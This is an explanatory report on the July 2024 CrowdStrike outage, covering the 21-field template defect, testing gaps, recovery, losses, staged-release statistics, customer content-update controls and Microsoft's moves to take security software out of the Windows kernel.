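# Staged rollout and kernel-access reforms after the July 2024 CrowdStrike outage, and what they imply for releasing AI updates

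## How one update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals lost access to patient records, and some bank employees could not log on. The Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of the US Congress, called the event "potentially one of the largest IT outages in history" in *Cyber Resiliency* (2024) and attributed it to human error rather than an attack.

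The update was a small data file with new instructions for spotting one kind of intrusion. It did so much damage because the program that read it ran in the core of Windows, and because CrowdStrike sent it to all its Windows customers at once. CrowdStrike and Microsoft have since begun changing both practices. Companies that release AI models face a related problem whenever they replace a model that many customers depend on.

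### Endpoint security software and the kernel

Endpoint security software detects and blocks attacks on endpoints, the machines at the edge of an organisation's network, such as laptops, desktops and servers. CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, consists of a cloud service and a program, called the sensor, on each customer machine. The sensor records activity on the machine and streams it to the cloud for analysis, and CrowdStrike can reconfigure the sensor remotely as threats change, as Cho, Humphreys and colleagues (2024) explain in *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update*, a briefing for Congress. The customers are mostly large organisations. They included 298 of the Fortune 500 and 43 of the 50 US states, according to the *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024), which the CrowdStrike senior vice president gave to a House subcommittee in September 2024.

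Windows runs code in two modes. Ordinary programs, such as browsers, run in user mode, where each has private memory that other programs cannot alter. If one crashes, the others keep running. The core of the operating system, the kernel, runs in kernel mode, along with many drivers, the add-on programs that extend it. Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode* explains that all kernel-mode code shares a single memory space, so if a driver there crashes, the whole machine crashes.

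The Falcon sensor includes a kernel driver, csagent.sys, because running in the kernel gives security software a view of the whole system and some protection against tampering. CrowdStrike loads the driver early during startup to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs do. This early start later made the crashed machines much harder to repair.

### Two ways of updating the sensor

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), published five days after the outage, describes two ways the company changes what the sensor does.

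One route is a new release of the sensor itself, including its code and machine-learning models. CrowdStrike puts each release through unit, integration, performance and stress tests, then runs it on its own machines, then offers it to early adopters, and finally to everyone. Customers can take the latest version (N) or stay one (N-1) or two (N-2) versions behind, and they can choose different versions for different parts of their fleet. Each Windows release also goes through Microsoft's driver certification programme.

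The other route is Rapid Response Content, which configures the existing sensor to detect new behaviour without changing its code. CrowdStrike delivers it in channel files, which the sensor stores on the machine's disk and reads. The company updates these files several times a day, according to its *Technical Details* (2024); IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024) puts the rate at 10 to 12 updates a day. Before July 2024, CrowdStrike checked this content with an automated validator and then published it without an early-adopter stage. The choice between N, N-1 and N-2 did not apply, so a customer that kept its sensors two versions back still received new content at the same time as everyone else.

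The reason for the difference was that attackers change their methods quickly, and a detection rule that arrives a week late may be of little use. CrowdStrike has stressed that Rapid Response Content is configuration data and "not code or a kernel driver". That is correct but less reassuring than it sounds, because the program that read the data ran in the kernel. The certification left the same gap, since CrowdStrike ran those tests with the channel files current at the time, and every later file reached the certified driver without going through certification again.

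### The twenty-first field

A piece of Rapid Response Content is like a completed form. The blank form, which CrowdStrike calls a Template Type, is part of the sensor and lists the fields that a detection rule may examine. An engineer writes a rule by filling in a pattern for each field, which produces a Template Instance. The sensor's Content Interpreter then compares those patterns with activity on the customer's machine.

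On 28 February 2024 CrowdStrike released sensor version 7.11, which added a Template Type for detecting the abuse of named pipes. Windows programs use named pipes to pass data to one another, and attackers' remote-control tools use them too. Channel File 291 contained the rules for this Template Type.

The new template's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor code that gathered the values for comparison supplied only 20, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The mismatch did no harm for almost five months because every rule for the template had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the interpreter did not need to look at the missing value.

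On 19 July CrowdStrike published two more rules for the template, and one of them had a specific pattern in the 21st field. On each machine that received the file, the crash then went as follows:

1. The sensor loaded the new version of Channel File 291. Nothing happened until Windows next notified the driver of named-pipe activity.
2. The driver collected the relevant data and prepared an array of 20 pointers. A pointer is a number that gives the location of something in memory; each of these led to one input value.
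3. Following the new rule, the Content Interpreter looked up the 21st entry. The array had ended, so it picked up whatever number lay next in memory and treated that as a pointer.
4. The code checked that this number was not zero. It was not zero, but it did not lead to valid memory either.
5. The driver tried to read from that location, and Windows stopped with a blue screen.

CrowdStrike had designed the interpreter to cope with bad content, but according to the debugger's description of this type of fault, ordinary exception handling cannot guard against it.

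Programmers call this common error an out-of-bounds read. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) notes that it ranked sixth in 2024 among the software weaknesses catalogued by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. An outside review for CrowdStrike confirmed that attackers could not have exploited this instance.

Microsoft reached the same diagnosis from its own crash data. Its *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* traces the crash reports to an out-of-bounds read in csagent.sys, at the same instruction that appears in CrowdStrike's analysis, and lists Channel File 291 among the files in memory. Microsoft did not work out how the file led to the bad read, so the account of 21 fields against 20 values is CrowdStrike's own. Microsoft's data fit that account, because the register that CrowdStrike identifies as holding the array position contained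 20 at the moment of the crash, which means the 21st entry when counting from zero.

According to the full analysis, the July file matched the template's definition, but the sensor code had been one value short of that definition since February. CrowdStrike's lasting repair was therefore to make the sensor supply 21 values. The July content triggered the defect, but the defect itself was introduced in a sensor release that had passed all its tests and gone out to customers in stages. CrowdStrike's shorter accounts are less clear about where the mistake lay, and could lead readers to conclude that the July file was malformed. The company's *Executive Summary* (2024) states that the sensor expected 20 input fields and the update provided 21, and Meyers told Congress that the July configuration contained "an extra input".

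### Why the tests missed it

CrowdStrike said it trusted the July content because of its March tests of the template, its validator's checks, and the good record of earlier rules for the same template. All three left the same case unchecked, as did the tests during development.

CrowdStrike's build process for the sensor did not compare the number of fields in the definition with the number of values in the code. Automated testing then relied on a fixed set of 12 test cases, which engineers had selected to represent normal use. These mainly checked that data flowed through the template correctly and that the right alerts appeared. The hand-picked data in the test channel file had a wildcard in the 21st field every time, so the tests would have passed whether the sensor supplied 20 values or 21.

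The stress test of 5 March could not have found the problem either. In such tests, CrowdStrike uses a rule that matches any value in the template's fields, then watches for trouble such as heavy resource use or too many detections. This is a reasonable way to test the system under load, but a rule that matches everything never has to examine a particular field.

The Content Validator, the program that checks content before publication, should have been the final safeguard. It compared each channel file with the template's definition. The definition listed 21 fields and the July rule used 21, so the file passed. The validator had no information about how the sensor actually behaved, so it could not detect that the sensor, rather than the rule, departed from the specification.

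CrowdStrike had released one rule for the template on 5 March and three more between 8 and 24 April. All four had worked, which probably made the fifth look safer than it was. But those four also had wildcards in the 21st field, so their success was no evidence about a rule without one.

CrowdStrike tested the first rule for each new template inside a working sensor, but did not test later rules this way. If engineers had loaded the July file onto a single Windows machine with a current sensor and waited for some named-pipe activity, the machine would almost certainly have crashed.

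Meyers described the crash as a confluence of factors and a scenario that had not occurred before in a decade of using the same processes. *Software is infrastructure* more harshly blames "key software malpractices": weak input validation, no check on the bounds of the array, poor validation of content, and inadequate testing of updates that interact with the kernel. That seems closer to the truth. Several oversights did have to combine to produce the crash, but checking that an array has a 21st entry before reading it is routine, and CrowdStrike added such a check within six days.

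### Seventy-eight minutes

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July, just after midnight in New York and early afternoon in Sydney. The company replaced it with a corrected version 78 minutes later, at 05:27 UTC. Any Windows machine with sensor version 7.11 or later that downloaded the file in that interval was liable to crash. Macs and Linux machines were unaffected because they do not use Channel File 291. Windows machines that were switched off throughout the interval were also unaffected, because they received the corrected file when they came online.

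The correction usually came too late for machines that had already crashed. The faulty file was still on disk, so each time a machine restarted, the driver loaded early, read the file and crashed the machine again. To escape this loop, the machine had to stay up long enough to connect to the network and download the replacement. Microsoft's *KB5042421*, the support page for the incident, records that some customers recovered their machines by restarting them several times. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised plugging the machine into a wired network first, because it would get online considerably faster than over Wi-Fi.

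Someone had to repair each of the remaining machines individually by starting Windows in safe mode, a stripped-down state for troubleshooting, finding the CrowdStrike folder, deleting every file whose name began with C-00000291, and restarting. If the disk was encrypted with BitLocker, Windows' built-in encryption, they might also need that machine's recovery key. For virtual servers in the cloud, which had no keyboard, administrators could detach the server's disk, attach it to a healthy server, delete the file there and move the disk back, or they could restore a snapshot from before 04:09.

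CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on 22 July. The next day it added the faulty file to its cloud list of known-bad files, which could get some machines out of the restart cycle if they had a strong network connection. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) write in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* that the repair required direct manual access to each computer. This slightly overstates the need for manual work, since restarts or the automated methods could repair some machines, but it describes what many IT departments went through that weekend.

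By the afternoon of 24 July, US Pacific time, the number of Windows sensors online was more than 97% of its level before the update. By 29 July it was about 99%, and the remaining gap was about the same size as the 1% variation CrowdStrike normally sees from week to week. These percentages cover all Windows sensors, including those that never crashed, so they don't show what share of the crashed machines customers had repaired. If most sensors had escaped the fault, the percentage would have been fairly high even on the first day.

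### The scale of the damage

*Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), which Microsoft published the day after the crash, estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total. Microsoft said the disruption was broad because CrowdStrike's customers were large organisations that run critical services. A home computer would seldom have had Falcon installed, but an airline might have had it on both its check-in desks and its crew-scheduling servers.

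Airlines suffered most visibly. By the time DW published *CrowdStrike outage*, they had cancelled more than 5,000 of the roughly 110,000 flights scheduled worldwide, according to the aviation analytics company Cirium. American, United, Delta, Allegiant and Spirit grounded flights in the United States, and Delta was still cancelling many after most of its rivals had recovered. At banks, transactions were delayed, customers could not reach their accounts, and employees could not log on, according to Cho and colleagues.

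The best measurements come from hospitals, because Tully and colleagues were already scanning hospital networks from the internet to detect ransomware attacks, so they had data from before, during and after the outage. They looked at US hospitals that use records software from Epic, a large supplier. Of the 2,232 hospitals with usable data, 759 (34%) had disruptions that coincided with the update. The researchers examined 1,098 affected services one by one and judged that 239 related directly to patient care, including access to medical scans, fetal monitoring and portals where staff view patient records.

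Of these outages, 58% of those that the team timed by scanning network addresses ended within six hours, and about 8% lasted more than 48. Scans from outside cannot show whether a hospital had a workaround or whether any patient was harmed. But the association with the update is hard to doubt, because on one of the team's two measures, hospital organisations averaged 6 failures a day in the two weeks before the update, 128 on the day of the update, and 10.5 a day afterwards.

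Estimates of the financial cost are less certain. The most widely quoted one, from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), is $5.4 billion in direct losses for the Fortune 500, excluding Microsoft. Parametrix judged that the outage disrupted 124 of the other 499 companies, including every airline. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reported an average loss of $43.6 million per affected company. Health care lost the most in total, followed by banking. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the losses.

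The $5.4 billion figure is a rough, order-of-magnitude estimate from a model, produced within days by Parametrix, a company that sells insurance against outages. It leaves out smaller firms, companies outside the United States, and the knock-on losses of businesses that relied on the affected companies, so the worldwide total was presumably higher. Parametrix also found that industries that depend on physical computers took longer to recover than those that run mostly in the cloud, as one would expect when someone has to visit each machine. That finding is probably more reliable than the dollar figure.

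### The first repairs to the code

CrowdStrike changed the content first because it could do so centrally. It altered the Content Validator to accept only a wildcard in the 21st field of Channel File 291. Installed sensors still supplied only 20 values, but no new rule could make them look for a 21st. The company scheduled a broader check for 19 August that would reject any rule examining more fields than the sensor supplied.

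On the day of the outage, CrowdStrike also wrote a patch for the tool that builds the sensor. The patch, which went into use on 27 July, checks that the number of inputs in each template matches the number the code provides. CrowdStrike ran the same check on its existing templates for every operating system and found no other mismatches.

Fixing the sensor took longer. On 25 July CrowdStrike added the missing bounds check to the Content Interpreter, along with a test that the array is as long as the content requires. While preparing these changes for release, it also corrected the template code to supply all 21 values. Because customers choose their own sensor versions, CrowdStrike prepared a hotfix for every Windows sensor version from 7.11 onwards, with general availability due by 9 August.

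Of these changes, the bounds check protects against the widest range of mistakes. The build-time count and the new validator rule both address one known problem, a mismatch in the number of fields, while the bounds check stops the interpreter from reading past the end of the array whatever the cause. It doesn't prevent other kinds of errors in the driver, so CrowdStrike also extended its testing. Automated tests now try a specific pattern in every field of every template, and the company tests each new rule separately before release. It also began fuzz testing, which feeds software large amounts of irregular input to see what breaks, and hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code.

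All of this made CrowdStrike less likely to release a faulty file. It could still release one, so the last finding in its root cause analysis was that Rapid Response Content should go out in stages, as new versions of the sensor already did.

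## How staged release works and how CrowdStrike adopted it

In a staged release, the vendor sends an update to a small group of machines, waits to see whether anything goes wrong, and only then sends it to a larger group. This approach assumes that some faults will get past every test, and it limits the damage from such a fault to hundreds or thousands of machines instead of millions. CrowdStrike had long released its sensor this way, and within three weeks of the outage it reported doing the same for Rapid Response Content.

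### The procedure

A staged release usually runs as follows:

1. The vendor tests the update internally. After the automated tests, it installs the update on its own employees' machines, which programmers call dogfooding.
2. The vendor sends the update to a canary, the first small group of machines. The name comes from the birds that coal miners once carried to warn them of poisonous gas.
3. The vendor waits. During this bake time the machines send back telemetry, which consists of automatic reports on how they are running.
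4. The vendor compares the telemetry with its acceptance checks, such as a limit on the number of crashes.
5. If the update passes, the vendor promotes it to the next deployment ring, which is larger, and waits and checks again. If the update fails, the vendor stops the release and rolls back to the previous version.

CrowdStrike describes this sequence for content in its root cause analysis. A new detection rule that passes the canary moves through successively wider rings, with more bake time after each promotion. The company wants the rings to reveal system crashes, sudden rises in false alarms, and performance problems.

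False alarms belong on that list because the sensor can block what it identifies as an attack. A rule that misclassified a common Windows program as malware could stop that program on every machine, which might be little better for users than a crash.

The three also differ in how easy they are to measure. A slow machine can still report its performance, but a crashed machine reports nothing while it is down, so the vendor has to look for machines that have stopped reporting as well as for error messages. False alarms are the hardest to measure, because a new rule has no normal rate of detections to compare with. A jump in detections might mean that the rule is wrong or that it has found a real attack that previously went undetected, and someone usually has to look at examples to tell which.

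These subtleties would not have mattered on 19 July 2024, because a canary would have begun to fail almost at once. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1,000 Windows machines and taken the same 78 minutes to react, at most 1,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Representative Mark Green, who chaired the U.S. House committee that questioned CrowdStrike in September 2024, thought that this one change would have prevented what happened. He was very probably right about the global outage, although the canary machines would still have crashed.

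Those machines would also have needed repair, because a rollback cannot reliably reach a machine stuck in a restart loop. To address this, the Windows and macOS sensors now detect a crash loop and automatically move the machine into safe mode, according to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025).

### How large a canary has to be

Suppose that a fault affects a share *p* of all machines, and that the vendor picks *n* machines at random for the canary. Each machine has a probability of 1 − *p* of escaping the fault. All *n* machines escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability that at least one of them shows the fault is

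P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For this probability to be at least 95%, (1 − *p*)^*n* must be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, the canary needs about 3/*p* machines, which statisticians call the rule of three.

The table applies the exact formula to faults of different frequencies. The last column shows how many machines each fault would affect in a release to 8.5 million, the number that crashed in July 2024.

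| Share of machines with the fault | Canary needed for 95% | Chance that a canary of 1,000 shows it | Affected machines out of 8.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 2 | over 99.9% | 7,650,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | over 99.9% | 85,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 63% | 8,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 9.5% | 850 |

Channel File 291 belongs at the top of the table. Among Windows machines with a recent enough sensor, *p* was probably close to 1, because ordinary named-pipe activity triggered the crash. The 3/*p* shortcut overstates the number of machines needed when *p* is this large. Even if the file had crashed only half of the machines it reached, five machines would have been enough to detect the fault with 95% confidence, so CrowdStrike didn't need an elaborate system of rings to find it.

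A fault that affects one machine in 10,000 is harder to catch. It might appear only when the sensor runs alongside one version of one printer driver, for instance. A canary group of 1,000 machines would miss it nine times out of ten, and the vendor would need about 30,000 machines to have a good chance of seeing it.

Rare faults also do less damage, though, which is why a vendor uses several rings instead of one canary followed by everyone else. By the same formula, if *n* machines show no fault, the vendor can be 95% confident that *p* is below 3/*n*. If the next ring has ten times as many machines, the expected number affected is then below 10*n* × 3/*n*, or 30, whether the release is going from 1,000 machines to 10,000 or from 100,000 to a million. A vendor that went straight from a clean canary of 1,000 to 8.5 million machines could be 95% confident only that the fault would affect fewer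 than about 25,500.

Staged release depends on the vendor recognising a fault when it appears. Computers also crash for other reasons, so a rare fault can be hard to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that one machine in 1,000 crashes on an ordinary day. A ring of 30,000 machines then has about 30 ordinary crashes a day, give or take five or six. A bad update that crashes one machine in 10,000 would add only three, which would not stand out. The ring would need about 900,000 machines, with 900 ordinary crashes and 90 extra ones, before the extra crashes reached three times the normal random variation.

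With better diagnosis, the vendor can do without most of those machines. A crash report names the driver that failed, so CrowdStrike can count only the crashes in its own driver, csagent.sys, which should normally be very few. When a computer slows down, no such report identifies the cause, so the vendor may still need a large number of machines to detect the problem.

### Faults that slip through the rings

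Bake time limits which faults a canary can detect. If a fault affects a fraction *p* of machines and has appeared on a fraction *f* of those when the vendor makes its decision, its effective frequency in the canary is *pf*, so the canary needs about 3/(*pf*) machines to detect it. For example, if a fault affects one machine in 1,000 but appears on only 1% of those within four hours, a vendor that waits four hours needs 300,000 machines, rather than the 3,000 it would need with unlimited time.

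For some faults, *f* is zero. A program that slowly uses up memory might run well for a week and then freeze. If the vendor waits only one day before widening the release, no canary group is large enough to reveal the fault. The same goes for a conflict with payroll software that runs only at the end of the month.

The defect behind the July outage is an extreme example. It passed through a staged release of the sensor and then went undetected for 142 days. A longer bake time could not realistically have caught it, because the fault appeared only with a particular kind of rule.

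Running an older sensor would not have protected customers either, because staying behind helps only if someone else finds the fault in the meantime. According to IT guidance from Mount Holyoke College, the default policy is to run one version behind the latest, which usually means a sensor not much more than 30 days old. At that pace, even customers who stayed two versions behind would have moved to a sensor with the defect well before July.

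A vendor should stage every kind of change that can alter what its software does, including changes to data.

The formula also assumes that the canary is a random sample, but it seldom is. On 19 July a canary of a million Macs would have shown no crashes, because the faulty file affected only Windows machines. Less obvious mismatches are hard to avoid. Employees of a security company tend to have recent laptops with standard software, while its customers include airports with old check-in terminals and hospitals with specialised medical programs.

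Relying on volunteers may make the sample worse. Meyers, CrowdStrike's witness at the hearing, suggested the early adopter programme for systems that customers use for testing. That is good advice for an individual customer, but test machines often have clean installations and little to do, so a canary group made up of them would miss faults that arise only under a normal workload.

A vendor can reduce this problem by choosing some machines from each important group, such as each Windows version or each industry, and applying the formula within each group. Finding a fault that affects one machine in 1,000 within any of 20 groups then takes about 3,000 machines from each, or 60,000 in all. Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) describes pacing a release across such varied machines as a common difficulty in the industry, which Microsoft discussed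 with security vendors at a meeting in September 2024.

CrowdStrike has tried to cover some of this variety before release. Its Falcon Super Lab tests thousands of combinations of operating system, kernel, hardware and other companies' software, and in July 2025 CrowdStrike said it would add tests that imitate specific customers' environments. A lab can test a known combination however rare it is in the field, but the rings remain the better test for combinations that nobody at the vendor has thought of.

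### What CrowdStrike has changed and disclosed

On 24 July 2024, in its first review of the outage, CrowdStrike promised staged release for content. By 6 August it listed the new ring process as complete, along with a first set of controls for customers. Both came quickly, presumably because the company could adapt a method it already used for the sensor.

Meyers described the new release order at the U.S. House hearing. Content goes first to CrowdStrike's own machines, then to customers who signed up as early adopters, then to general availability, and last to customers who chose to wait longer. He said CrowdStrike now treats content updates as code.

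In its July 2025 account, CrowdStrike also reported a new Content Distribution System that moves updates through the rings automatically, "guided by golden signals". CrowdStrike did not define the term, which software engineers use for a few basic measures of a system's health, such as its error rate and load.

Neither the root cause analysis nor the 2025 account gives the number of rings, their sizes, the bake times or the thresholds that stop a release, and the protection depends almost entirely on those numbers. CrowdStrike's description fits both a canary of 100 machines for ten minutes and one of 100,000 machines for a day. The smaller canary would have caught the fault in Channel File 291, but it would have only a 1% chance of including a machine with a fault that affects one in 10,000.

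The Record's *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident* (2024) reported that no one in Congress asked Meyers how the checks would differ, and that CrowdStrike did not answer emailed questions about this. The company may have good reasons to keep some details from attackers, but it could still publish how many updates the rings have stopped, which would be the most direct evidence that they work.

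Staging is also harder because CrowdStrike releases an update roughly every two hours. If each took 12 hours to pass through the rings, five or six would be in progress at any time, and a machine in an early ring might be running several unproven updates at once. If it crashed, engineers would have to work out which update was to blame. They could shorten the bake time, which would reveal fewer faults, or combine several updates into one release, which would delay some of them.

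Meyers told the committee that he did not believe treating content as code was an industry standard. Other vendors had been releasing some of their updates gradually. *Standing on the Windows platform, waiting for change*, by the British security company Sophos, describes a system for releasing software and turning on new features step by step. Sophos can also switch a feature off for one customer, one software version or everyone. Such a switch, called a feature flag, can be faster than a rollback because the vendor does not have to replace the software. Microsoft named Broadcom, Sophos and Trend Micro as companies that had shared their methods, and it later required other vendors to release updates gradually.

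It is less clear whether these companies were equally careful with detection data. The Sophos article is mainly about software and features, although it also recommends gradual release for any update that changes a system's behaviour. So Meyers may have been right about the industry's habits.

But the danger was not new. Representative Eric Swalwell told the hearing that a faulty update from the security company Symantec had caused blue screens in 2007. He said Symantec then began releasing updates incrementally, built an automatic rollback and removed code from the Windows kernel. CrowdStrike sent Channel File 291 to all of its Windows customers at once 17 years later, and the Symantec precedent weakens any defence based on what other vendors were doing.

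### What customers can now set

Customers, who before the outage could delay only the sensor, now have a good deal of control over content too. CrowdStrike's *content_update_policy*, a page of documentation for administrators, divides content into four categories: sensor operations, system-critical content, vulnerability management, and rapid response lists of what to allow or block. For each category, a customer can choose among these settings:

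- Early access, which delivers new content before its general release.
- General availability, with a delay of 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 24, 48 or 72 hours.
- Pause, which stops new content. Customers cannot choose this for system-critical content.
- A pinned version, which holds the category at one fixed version until the customer changes it.

CrowdStrike does not let customers pause system-critical content, but according to the same page, they can pin it to a fixed version. The ban therefore discourages customers from refusing important updates but does not really stop them. At the hearing, Meyers confirmed that CrowdStrike cannot overrule a customer's choice, however urgent the update.

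Customers apply these settings to groups of machines, which may be the most useful part of the reform. A hospital can put its test computers on early access, its office computers on general availability, and its patient-record servers on a 24-hour delay. This gives the hospital its own small staged release, with test computers that resemble its other machines much more closely than CrowdStrike's do. Even if an update causes no problems on the test computers, the delay makes it unlikely that the update will take down the office computers and the record servers in the same hour.

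CrowdStrike customers can set different delays for different types of content. A sample policy for critical systems in the company's technical documentation delays sensor operations content by 72 hours, system-critical content by 48 and vulnerability management content by 24, and delivers the rapid response lists immediately. The policy is only an example, but it is sound to delay content that can wait while immediately delivering whatever loses its value fastest.

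Customers can also intervene during a release. CrowdStrike's *Content Update Policies*, which documents the same controls for programmers, lists overrides that pause, allow or revert updates, and a setting for which policy takes precedence. A dashboard shows each release's progress through early access and general availability, and when each machine last received an update.

In the settings, "rapid response" refers to lists of what to allow or block, whereas Channel File 291 carried rules that match behaviour. The documentation does not specify which category now covers such rules, so pausing "rapid response" might not stop another file like Channel File 291.

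More choice also means more variety among customers' machines. Leaving pinned versions aside, the settings allow 13,310 policies (eleven options for each of three categories, and ten for system-critical content). Most customers will use only a few of them, but the July crash came from a mismatch between a sensor and a rule. A customer who pins one category while the others keep updating may therefore run a combination that CrowdStrike has not tested.

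It is hard to tell how many customers use these controls, because CrowdStrike's 2025 account describes them but gives no usage figures. For the sensor, Mount Holyoke's guidance recommends starting with the default. Many administrators probably do the same with content, and if so, CrowdStrike's choice of default matters more than the number of options it offers.

### Speed against caution

The main objection to staged release in security software is that an update can't protect a machine that hasn't received it. CrowdStrike built its business on fast response. Meyers testified that threats change "sometimes minute by minute", and warned that customers who delay content go without the latest threat information. Elia Zaitsev, the company's chief technology officer, made the stronger claim in CrowdStrike's *Falcon for IT Risk based Patching Accelerates Cybersecurity and IT Consolidation* (2025)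 that attackers exploit known vulnerabilities "within minutes".

Zaitsev was announcing a product that helps companies install security patches, and he was complaining about organisations whose separate IT and security teams delay fixes. His complaint is little evidence of how much harm results when a detection rule arrives four hours late. But the objection is serious when attackers are already using a new technique against many companies and only a new rule can detect it, because every hour of delay will harm some customers.

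Few of the daily updates can be that urgent. According to CrowdStrike, the update that caused the outage was meant to gather telemetry on possible new attack techniques, so a day's delay would probably have done customers very little harm. A machine waiting for new content also keeps the rest of its protection, including the sensor's machine-learning models, which work separately from Rapid Response Content.

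Meyers said that CrowdStrike had sent out 10 to 12 updates every day since it began using them, and that its validator had been in place for more than a decade. That makes about 40,000 updates in ten years. One of them crashed 8.5 million machines, so releasing to everyone at once crashed an average of a little over 200 machines per update. By this rough measure, staging is worthwhile if delaying a typical update leads to fewer than 200 extra break-ins.

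An average based on a single outage is unreliable, and a break-in can do much more harm than a crash. Ransomware can spread from one computer to a whole network, while a crashed machine harms mainly the people who depend on it. If one break-in does as much harm as ten crashes, the threshold falls to about 20 break-ins per update. That would still be a lot for a few hours' delay to a routine update, because most machines would not encounter the new attack technique in that time and other defences would stop some of the attacks. For ordinary content, the benefits of staging seem to far outweigh the harm from delay.

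For urgent content, the vendor can spend less time in each ring instead of skipping rings. Ten minutes on a few hundred busy machines would have been enough to find the fault in Channel File 291, and few attacks move so fast that a ten-minute delay would decide the outcome. A vendor that hurries may miss faults that are rare or slow to appear. That risk is reasonable during an active attack, because those faults would normally harm fewer machines, or harm them later, when the vendor may have time to withdraw the update.

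The case for long delays is weaker. Holding content back for 72 hours instead of 12, for example, helps a customer only if other people are likely to discover a fault in the extra 60 hours. For a crash like the one in July 2024, almost all of the benefit of waiting comes in the first hour. Longer delays make most sense for machines that would be very costly to repair and are well protected by other defences, such as a factory's control computers on an isolated network.

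### If most customers choose to wait

Delaying an update works because other customers install it first. Each customer would prefer that others take that risk, but if every customer waited, the delay would achieve nothing. An update that everyone receives after 72 hours is no safer than one that everyone receives at once, because a faulty update would still crash their machines, three days later.

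An early group of about 30,000 machines, or 0.35% of 8.5 million, would have a 95% chance of revealing a fault that affects one machine in 10,000. The great majority of customers could therefore wait without weakening the canary test, provided that the early group was representative of the rest. If that group shrank to 3,000 machines, the chance of catching the same fault would fall to 26%.

The makeup of the early group is therefore a bigger worry than its size. Customers with the most to lose, such as hospitals and airlines, have the most reason to wait. If they all wait, the early rings will not include the unusual software they run, and faults that affect only them will first appear when the update reaches them. Large customers can avoid this by putting a few production machines, not just test machines, on early access.

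Widespread delay would also slow CrowdStrike's learning about new attacks. Meyers compared the company's customers to a population with "community immunity", because an attack on one of them helps CrowdStrike protect the others. New content is often meant to collect information about new techniques, as the July update was, but it collects nothing from machines that have not installed it. If most machines ran three days behind, CrowdStrike would see less of each new attack during its first three days, and even customers who updated promptly would be somewhat less safe.

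Customers already have some incentives to update early. Early adopters get new protection first. According to Mount Holyoke's guidance, CrowdStrike also recommends staying within two versions of the latest sensor for coverage under its breach warranty. CrowdStrike could attach a similar condition to content updates.

It could also make the last and largest ring safer by spreading deliveries over several hours, so that customers who chose a 72-hour delay would not all receive the update in the same minute. The first customers to receive it would then serve as a canary for the rest of the ring.

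## Moving security software out of the Windows kernel

Staged release limits how many machines a faulty update reaches, and Microsoft has been working to reduce the harm it does to each one. Security products would be safer to update if more of their code ran in user mode, where a crash normally stops only one program. On 17 November 2026 Microsoft released the Windows endpoint security platform (WESP) for Windows 11, a set of interfaces that let a security product observe and block activity without its own kernel driver. Vendors don't have to use it, and CrowdStrike plans to use it alongside its existing kernel-level protection.

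### Why security software runs in the kernel

One reason security vendors use kernel drivers is that a driver can start early enough to catch malware before ordinary programs run. Windows has a class of drivers for this, called Early Launch Antimalware (ELAM), which start before most others, and CrowdStrike has one. The main Sophos driver also starts at this stage, before Windows has mounted the system drive. According to Sophos' *Driving lessons*, the driver has to take all its settings from the service entry Windows keeps for it, because it can't read files yet.

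The kernel also lets security software monitor the whole machine and block operations. Windows notifies drivers when a process starts or a program opens a file, and a driver can refuse the operation. For some operations, the Sophos driver makes the program wait while a Sophos service in user mode decides whether to allow them. User-mode programs could already receive events from a logging system called Event Tracing for Windows. But Sophos pointed out that this system never pauses an operation for a product to make that decision, and that it omits some details needed for effective protection.

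Security software also has to resist tampering. An intruder with administrator rights can shut down security software that runs as an ordinary program. Windows lets antimalware services run as protected processes, which are much harder to stop, but a kernel driver can end any process, even a protected one. Sophos describes this as a common technique in malware campaigns. A vendor with its own driver can at least respond with the same level of access.

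Microsoft also gives performance as a reason for using the kernel, since a driver may handle heavy network traffic faster than a user-mode program. In addition, a company that wanted to register its product as an antivirus program, and so switch off Microsoft Defender, had to supply a kernel driver called an early launch antimalware (ELAM) driver, even if it had no other use for kernel code.

As a result, kernel drivers are very common in this industry. Microsoft publishes a list of drivers that intercept file operations. In August 2024, the security researcher msuiche found 2,069 drivers on it and attributed 1,152 of them to 637 endpoint security vendors. The 1,152 figure probably overstates the number of security drivers in current use, because the list includes every driver for which a company requested a place, and one of the categories counted, activity monitors, can include non-security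 software. But the list also leaves out drivers that handle only network traffic, such as two of Sophos's five kernel drivers.

Microsoft had already moved some of its own code out of the kernel because of the risk of crashes, including the part of Windows that reads font files. A week after the outage, it recommended that security vendors similarly keep only a small sensor in the kernel to collect data and enforce decisions, and do everything else in user mode, including reading new content. Vendors could do this without waiting for a new platform.

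### Earlier attempts to limit kernel access

Microsoft had tried to restrict security vendors' access to the kernel before. The 64-bit version of Windows Vista, which went on general sale in January 2007, included PatchGuard, a feature that stopped the machine if it found changes to the kernel's own code or main tables. Some security products worked by making such changes, and Symantec and McAfee objected that Microsoft was shutting them out while entering their market. Microsoft kept PatchGuard but agreed to add official interfaces for some of what the vendors had been doing. Vendors could also still load ordinary drivers into the kernel, as CrowdStrike later did.

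Vista also brought a less contentious change, the Windows Filtering Platform, which lets software observe and block network messages through a standard Microsoft mechanism (*Defensive Technology*, 2025). *Defensive Technology* notes that several important Windows security features now rely on it. WESP applies much the same idea to files and processes.

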